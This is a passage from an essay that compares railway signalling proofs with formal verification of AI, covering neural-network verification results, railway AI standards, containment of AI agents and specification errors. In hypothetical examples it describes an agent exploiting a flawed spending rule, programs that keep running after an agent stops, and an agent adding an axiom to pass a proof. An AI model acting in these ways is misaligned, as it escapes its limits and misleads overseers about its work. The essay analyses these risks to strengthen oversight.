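Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part, with 25 sets of problems. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These are some of the winning tool's results:

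| Network | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

"Solved" means the tool either proved the property or found a counterexample. The transformers were much harder than VGG-16 despite being almost 2,000 times smaller, partly because the organisers of the transformer set had removed the easy problems. Large language models are also transformers, and they have billions of parameters.

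Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This may be a real advance, but the problem set is a poor test of whether a tool's proofs are correct. The set's designers had removed most of the problems with counterexamples, so a tool that always returned "proved" would score well.

Many of the tools also assume exact real numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds them. As with the eight-bit braking program, a proof about ordinary arithmetic may not hold on the actual machine, though here the danger is limited to results very close to a boundary. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

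The aircraft network is the closest to signalling. Its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can write rules about physical quantities. For example, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. When researchers first checked these networks, some proofs took days or never finished. In 2026 three tools solved every problem with a time limit of about two minutes per problem.

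For image classifiers, the usual property to prove is local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for every picture that differs only slightly from one it classifies correctly. Ladner and colleagues report that a network trained to make such proofs easier correctly classified 84% of the pictures in a standard collection of small photographs. The winning tool could prove robustness for 66% when each colour value (from 0 to 255) could change by up to 2. For a network trained for changes of up to 8, the figures were 57% and 35%.

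### No formula for an obstacle

Local robustness doesn't show that the original answer was right. If a network misses a person in one photograph, a tool could prove that it also misses the person in every similar photograph. A proof about one photograph taken in sunshine also doesn't cover a different scene in fog.

An obstacle-detection system has to determine whether something is blocking the track. An interlocking can get a similar fact from a track circuit, but a camera supplies only brightness values. Nobody knows a formula over those values that is true exactly when the track is blocked, and anyone who did could program it directly instead of training a network. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the similar example of a physicist, who can usually program a rocket-steering algorithm but not the process by which they recognise their own mother.

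Driverless metros can avoid the problem by running in tunnels and using platform doors to keep people off the track. A driverless train on an open line has to detect obstacles and work out whether they are on its own track, since a person standing on a platform isn't in the way.

Engineers can still prove part of such a system. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), which concerns driverless freight trains, separates detecting an obstacle from reacting to it. Suppliers can use conventional methods under EN 50128 to develop the reaction, such as braking when the detector reports an obstacle. For the detector, the paper proposes redundant channels and an estimate of how often they fail.

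Suppose each of two detectors misses one obstacle in 1,000, and the train brakes if either detector reports an obstacle. If their failures are independent, together they miss one in a million. But if the second detector also misses a tenth of the obstacles that the first misses, perhaps because both were trained on too few pictures of fog, together they miss one in 10,000. Independently written programs can also fail on the same inputs. Using two detectors this way also nearly doubles the number of false alarms if these are rare and the detectors seldom raise them at the same time.

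### AI in the railway standards

When EN 50128 was the current standard, it offered no way to certify a detector trained with machine learning. The safe.trAIn project tried to build a safety argument for such a detector on a driverless regional train. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) reports that no safety standard at the time described how to develop or assure safety-critical machine learning.

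The successor, EN 50716, grades artificial intelligence and machine learning as "not recommended" at all four safety integrity levels. A supplier can still use a technique with that grade if it records its reasons. But CENELEC lists four problems that it isn't confident existing techniques can solve. The training data may leave out situations that occur in service, and small changes to a picture can change the answer completely. It is also hard to verify the trained software and to show that it has learned the right function.

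CENELEC goes too far when it says that engineers can't supplement tests of trained software with static analysis, because VNN-COMP's tools analyse trained networks without running them on individual inputs. The first and last problems it raises are harder to answer. It observes that machine learning is useful where truth tables and Boolean logic can't fully express the requirements, but in those cases a prover has no complete specification to check the software against.

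The April 2026 draft amendment to EN 50716 leaves the technical requirements unchanged. CENELEC says it mainly adds guidance on AI tools for software development. BSI, the British standards body, says the amendment should also acknowledge possible uses of AI in areas that aren't safety-critical.

### "Do not deceive"

Text poses the same difficulty as pictures. Whether the sentence "the bridge is open" is deceptive depends on the bridge and on what the system has learned about it, neither of which is in the sentence. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because they typically have no analytical form.

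One set of problems in the 2026 competition comes fairly close. It includes a small network that recognises when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is a machine, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. Researchers took example questions, generated rewordings and converted each into a list of 30 numbers. For each question, they took the smallest box that contained all its rewordings and asked whether the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Including similar problems about medical questions, there were 1,080 boxes. The two best tools found proofs for 418 and counterexamples for 662.

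Each box only approximates "every way of asking this question". A user's wording might fall outside it, and then the proof doesn't apply. Some points inside it may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may never occur in practice.

Checking every possible prompt one by one is infeasible. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. An interlocking can have far more states than that, but its prover reasons about them together. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that proofs about language models likewise need a set of inputs whose structure a tool can exploit.

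*BEAVER* (2025) has the more modest aim of calculating guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's output breaks a rule. The tool explores possible outputs, starting with the most probable. Suppose it has found that outputs with a total probability of 90% obey the rule and outputs with 2% break it. The remaining 8% could obey or break it, so the probability of a violation is between 2% and 10%, and further exploration narrows the range. A program must still be able to check the rule, which is possible for "never print this password" but not for "never deceive".

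### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes to build AI systems that come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. It requires three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system's environment behaves
- a safety specification, which states what must not happen in that world
- a verifier, which establishes that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model

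In the toy braking program, the assumed braking rate is the world model and the safety requirement is the specification. The proposal also allows weaker guarantees than a proof, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model doesn't have to be complete, but it should err on the side of caution where possible, as CLEARSY's models of the Octys train control system do.

In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the scheme only moves the problem, because somebody must now show that the world model matches the real world. He would prefer researchers to work out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that people should be "extremely skeptical" of promises of strong guarantees against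 major AI threats in the near term.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply defending the proposal, treats these two critiques as the most substantial. In the first comment under Dickson's post, another defender accepted most of his specific points but drew a different conclusion. The commenter expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and expects AI systems to become far better at mathematics.

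Hatfield-Dodds's objection is correct, but it applies to railways too. The proof of the braking program relies on assumptions about physical conditions, such as whether the rails are wet. The proof was still worthwhile because those assumptions are easier to deal with. Engineers can measure how well trains brake and add a margin. For an AI system that advises millions of people, the world model would have to predict what those people believe and do, and nobody knows how to check such a model.

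The defender's first argument shows that guarantees would be valuable but doesn't show that they are achievable. The second argument is stronger for proofs than for specifications. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) gives "do no harm" as an example of a property that developers would have to write in a formal language, and even a better mathematician would still need somebody to decide what counts as harm.

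### A proved limit around a learned component

On railways, train protection limits what the automatic driving software can do. EN 50716 describes a general version of this called a safety bag, a monitor on a separate computer that makes sure the main computer's actions are safe, even if they aren't correct. The table that grades machine learning as "not recommended" lists the safety bag as "recommended".

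*Containment Verification* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. The agent can act only by sending requests of a fixed form to a program around it, and developers prove limits on what that program allows. For example, an agent that buys supplies might have a budget of 100 euros:

```
pay(a):  IF a > 0 and spent + a <= 100
         THEN spent := spent + a, send the payment
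         ELSE refuse
```

The invariant is that `spent` is never more than 100. It holds at the start, when `spent` is 0, and a payment goes through only if the new total is within the budget. The proof works the same way as the one for the miniature interlocking. It relies on no assumptions about the neural network, so it holds however badly the agent behaves.

The specification can still be wrong. Suppose the developer leaves out `a > 0` and the bank ignores negative payments. The agent can request a payment of −50, which lowers `spent` to −50, and then pay 150. The invariant holds throughout, but the agent has exceeded its budget. A rule can also be true only because it never applies, as when it limits an action called `transfer` but the agent uses one called `pay`.

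*Containment Verification* acknowledges two larger gaps. Its proofs cover a model of the surrounding program, not the running code, and they can't cover truthfulness or deception. The program can limit whom an agent emails, but it can't ensure that the emails are true. The proof's value also depends on which actions are permitted. If one of them is "run any command", a limit on `pay` does little, because the agent may be able to pay some other way.

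Even so, this is probably the most useful practice for AI developers to copy from railways, because it doesn't require a formula for good behaviour. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its research agenda. It argues that verification could secure a large share of the vulnerable components around AI systems, but can't remove every risk.

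The approach works less well when the protective component gets its information from the learned one. A metro's train protection can overrule the automatic driver because it has its own sources for the train's position and speed. But a proved braking program may depend entirely on a learned detector to find obstacles, and if the detector misses an obstacle, the program lets the train continue. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) makes the same point about robots, that a verified program can act unsafely when the state it observes is wrong.

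### When is stopping safe?

Being stopped is a safe state for many AI agents. If an agent is editing a copy of a program and stops halfway, the original still runs. If the software around an agent blocks a payment for office supplies, a person can approve it the next day.

Stopping isn't safe when the situation gets worse without action. A system that controls the cooling of a chemical plant or drives a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't safely switch off. These systems are more like aircraft than trains. A chatbot can usually refuse to answer, but refusing can do harm if someone is asking what to do about an overdose.

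Whether it is safe to stop an agent sometimes depends on when it stops. Suppose an agent moves money by withdrawing it from one account and then depositing it in another. If it stops between the two steps, the money is missing. Databases solve this with transactions, which carry out both steps or neither. Designers can therefore create a safe state where there wasn't one, as railway engineers did when they added a weight to the signal arm. They also have to deal with any programs the agent has launched, which may keep running after it stops.

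Stopping an AI agent can also come too late. A train protection system brakes before a collision, but stopping an agent after it has published a password doesn't make the password secret again. Each action therefore has to be checked before the agent takes it. This is possible for a budget limit, but checking for deception would need a rule for what counts as deception, and nobody has written one.

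Finally, something has to trigger the stop. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* describes systems that move to a safe state when observations disagree with the world model. This would catch a train that brakes less sharply than the model predicts. But when an obstacle detector misses a person, it reports a clear track. If the track is also clear in the world model, the two agree and the train doesn't brake.

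## Could customers, suppliers or assessors push AI developers towards proof?

AI, like railway signalling, has few suppliers, but it lacks most of the other conditions that helped proof spread. Developers replace their models within months, it is hard to name a customer with both the staff and the bargaining power that RATP had, and regulators mainly ask for tests and risk assessments. But AI systems now take weeks to produce machine-checked proofs that used to take experts years, so developers may need less pressure than Matra did.

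### Few suppliers, short-lived models

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five "frontier labs", the companies that build the most capable models. Each sells the same model to a huge number of customers, so it could spread the cost of a proof even more widely than Alstom does across its metros. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, already have AI systems that write proofs, whereas RATP had to pay for a proof tool, Atelier B, before Matra could use it on line 14.

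Product lifetimes are much less favourable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). It introduced Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, a date listed in Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). Line 14's software ran unmodified for at least 18 years, but only 24 weeks separate these two models. Suppose somebody could prove something useful about Opus 4.6 and needed four months to do it. The proof would be ready about seven weeks before Opus 5 came out, and it wouldn't apply to Opus 5, which has different parameters. (Customers can often keep using an older model for a while, so the proof would keep some value.)

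Proofs about the software around a model can last longer. The program from the previous section that limits an agent's spending to 100 euros is correct whatever the agent requests, so its proof still holds if the model changes. But developers change this software often too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the company's toolkit for building agents into formal models. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Any existing proof about the changed code would have needed rechecking.

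AI can do much of this maintenance. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), an agent searches for a faster version of a program and proves that it gives the same results as the original. Suppose the spending program adds up all past payments before each new one, and a developer wants it to keep a running total instead. The agent would have to prove that the two totals are always equal. If it succeeds, the old guarantee applies to the new code without any change to the rule about 100 euros. A specification can therefore stay in use long after the original code and proof have been replaced.

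### Who could play RATP's part?

Defence ministries and other large government buyers may have RATP's advantages of repeated orders, expert staff and the power to refuse. But if none of the five labs offered a proof, a ministry that insisted on one would have to do without the best models. RATP faced a milder version of this problem with B. Defence contracts are also often confidential, so outsiders might not know whether a ministry had asked for proof.

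Some technology companies have staff who can judge a proof. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) proved the correctness of parts of SymCrypt, the library that handles most encryption in Windows. Several of them work for Microsoft, and such a team could easily judge a proof from an AI supplier. But the project verified Microsoft's own code, so it doesn't show that the company demands proof from anyone else.

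A bank that wanted to let an AI agent make payments could demand less than RATP does. It could ask for a proof that no sequence of requests can push payments over a daily limit. The supplier would hand over the theorem, its assumptions and the proof, and the bank could run the proof checker itself. Running the checker takes far less expertise than finding proofs, which RATP does with PERF, but the bank would still need someone who can read the theorem.

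### What do assessors ask for?

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law for the most powerful AI models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law would have five elements, none of which is a requirement for proof: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier.

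Anthropic made a similar proposal in June 2026. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by companies above certain levels of AI revenue or research spending (Quartz, 2026). Independent evaluators would test for four dangers, including help with biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would also let the government block a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

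The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require proof. For high-risk uses, the Act asks for an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. CENELEC also issues the railway software standards. Authorities presume that a company following such a standard complies with the matching part of the law. A standard that accepted proof for the software around a model would therefore give AI developers the kind of certainty that EN 50716 gives signalling suppliers.

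Proof would not be much use for most of what these evaluators examine. They want to know, for example, whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which has no formal definition. But Anthropic's June proposal also asks developers to secure their whole development environment, so that nobody can steal a model's parameters. The parameters are stored in files, and rules determine who may read them. Amazon's Zelkova already proves properties of such rules. An assessor could therefore reasonably ask for a proof that no outsider has permission to read the files, although this wouldn't stop a thief who logs in with an employee's password.

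Assessors also need time and authority. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed American framework in which a government agency must evaluate each model before release but can't block it. If the agency misses its deadline, the developer can release the model. The framework also assumes an industry of private assessors that doesn't exist yet, whereas French railway assessors learned B over decades of projects.

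Evaluators inside a company may be better placed to push for proof. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the decision in September, and by November Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators. People with an employee's access could read specifications and question assumptions during development, as RATP's engineers did on line 14. RATP could also refuse the finished software, but access alone doesn't give evaluators that power.

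### How much cheaper has proof become?

The best-known large proof from before AI assistance is of seL4, the core of an operating system. It took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At 1,700 working hours a year, that is about four hours per line of code. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved the verified compiler CompCert from an older proof assistant, Rocq, to Lean in six weeks in 2026. Their task was easier than the original one because they had an existing proof to follow.

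The team on the SymCrypt project first spent about six months verifying one layer of an encryption algorithm. By September 2026 an agent needed about a week, plus a few days of human review, to specify, write and verify another whole algorithm. Ho and colleagues don't calculate a productivity gain from this, because their other tools improved during the project too.

Anthropic worked with the company Theorem on free software libraries that many other programs use. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program random inputs and watch for crashes. The project turned each test into a theorem stating that no input smaller than 64 megabytes crashes the program, and Claude wrote the proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 tests in 123 libraries.

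OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed. Like static analysis, though, the proofs don't rule out wrong answers.

Google DeepMind went further with the messaging app Signal. Over four weeks, its agents proved that a small program built on Signal's code keeps messages confidential and authentic, under stated assumptions about the underlying cryptography. The proof covers one-to-one messages but not key generation. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives its length as 6.5 million lines, while the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million".

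Autexier, writing about formal methods and language models, says that companies had used formal methods only where someone required them or where failure was extremely expensive. Hardly anyone would have paid for seL4-style proofs of 123 free libraries. Proof could therefore spread among AI developers if it is cheap, even without a customer like RATP requiring it, much as data validation spread among signalling suppliers.

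### Success rates

Success rates depend on how much of the work the AI does. In a standard test for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, people supply the specification and the code, and the AI only adds hints for the prover. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) gives the score from when the test first appeared, and *AxDafny* (2026) gives a later one. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) collects results for harder tasks. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that starts from a problem described in ordinary language.

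| What the AI had to write | System | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hints for Dafny's prover | Claude 3 Opus | 68% |
| Hints for Dafny's prover | AxDafny with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% |
| Code and proof in Dafny | Standard language models | 82% |
| Code and proof in Rust | Standard language models | 44% |
| Code and proof in Lean | Standard language models | 27% |
| Specification, code and proof | VCG with Claude Opus 4.7 | 8% |

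The rows come from different sets of problems, so the differences between them are only a rough guide. These models also predate the best ones of late 2026, which would probably score higher.

AI now proves theorems that people had failed to prove for generations. In November 2026 Anthropic published Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers more than 160 years old. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, and six checkers accepted it, although no human had read it, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). The previous month, OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers by its models, which spent an average of three hours on each result (Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026)).

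Such work doesn't require a large laboratory. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes using a personal subscription to have Claude formalise a recent theorem in financial mathematics. Although he calls himself "quite clueless" about the subject, he had a complete proof of over 100,000 lines three weeks later.

### Who writes the specification?

A proof checker can reject a bad proof, but it can't tell whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Vempaty and colleagues use the task of finding the largest number in a list. An AI system might produce this:

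```
method Max(nums) returns (r)
  ensures r >= 0
{
  r := 0;
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification, and it requires only that the result isn't negative. The program always returns 0, so the proof succeeds, but for the list 5, 3, 7 the answer should be 7. Requiring the result to be at least as large as every number in the list rules out 0 but still allows 1,000. The specification must also require the result to be in the list. Someone then has to decide what should happen if the list is empty, and that depends on what the program is for.

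This happens in practice. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier method for generating verified programs and found that Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results on a set of simple tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line, which states what a program's result must satisfy, so Dafny had checked only properties such as termination. Their own system, VCG, always links the proof to a separate specification, but 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

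A specification can also define the right answer but omit other requirements, such as speed or memory use. On a set of medium-difficulty programming problems, AxDafny verified 52 programs out of 100, but only 6 of those passed the ordinary tests. Of the rest, 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory. Translating the programs from Dafny into Python may have slowed them down, but the proofs did not require them to be fast.

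If proof takes much less work, the specification therefore accounts for most of the work that remains. Suppose a project spends 20 person-months writing and reviewing the specification and 80 on the proof. If AI cuts the 80 to 1, the total falls from 100 to 21, about a fifth of the original, and 20 of those 21 person-months go to the specification.

AI can help with this work too, though people still have to judge the result. The SymCrypt team copied published encryption standards into Lean almost line by line so that reviewers could compare the two side by side. The team also ran the specifications on official test examples and proved expected properties, such as that decryption reverses encryption. Google DeepMind's team put two old bugs back into Signal's code and confirmed that each violated a theorem.

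It is much easier to specify what to prove in some domains than in others. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, and mathematicians have long agreed on what it means, so they could trust a machine-checked proof without reading it. The Signal proof depends on 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, and an error in them could undermine the guarantee. Even so, there are 250 lines of proof for every line that has to be trusted. Encryption also has published standards, much as railways have signalling principles, but most of the software that AI developers write has no equivalent.

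### How far can anyone trust an AI-written proof?

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann made the optimists' case in *Prediction* in December 2025 (Kleppmann, 2025). He argues that writing proofs is an ideal task for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. He also expects AI to increase the need for proof, since he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Proofs written in 2026 have largely borne out his forecast about cost.

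In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) agrees that AI has brought formal verification into the mainstream but wants to abolish the phrase "formally verified software". When a proof took years, readers could assume that the researchers had chosen a worthwhile property, because their reputations depended on it. An AI agent can now produce many proofs of trivial properties. Keles therefore wants every claim to state which properties were proved and what the proof assumes. Assessors could adopt that rule at once, and railway assessors already ask similar questions about a B proof.

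Mathematicians have run into the same problem. Of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released with its papers, about 38 didn't state the theorem that the paper claimed, according to Novaknown. The proofs in those files can be valid, but they prove something else. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity when translating mathematics from ordinary language, so a Lean proof needn't correspond to the written argument it came from. This is a good reason to read the formal theorem rather than rely on a summary, but a customer who finds a requirement ambiguous can ask what it means.

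The checker can also have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a flaw in Lean and recommends extra tests when AI has written the code. An agent under pressure to finish could add the difficult step as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. For the spending program, it might add "`spent` is never more than 100". A tool can list a proof's axioms automatically, and a second checker can guard against flaws in the first, as the two translators did on line 14. Both precautions take so little effort that a customer or assessor could require them of every supplier.
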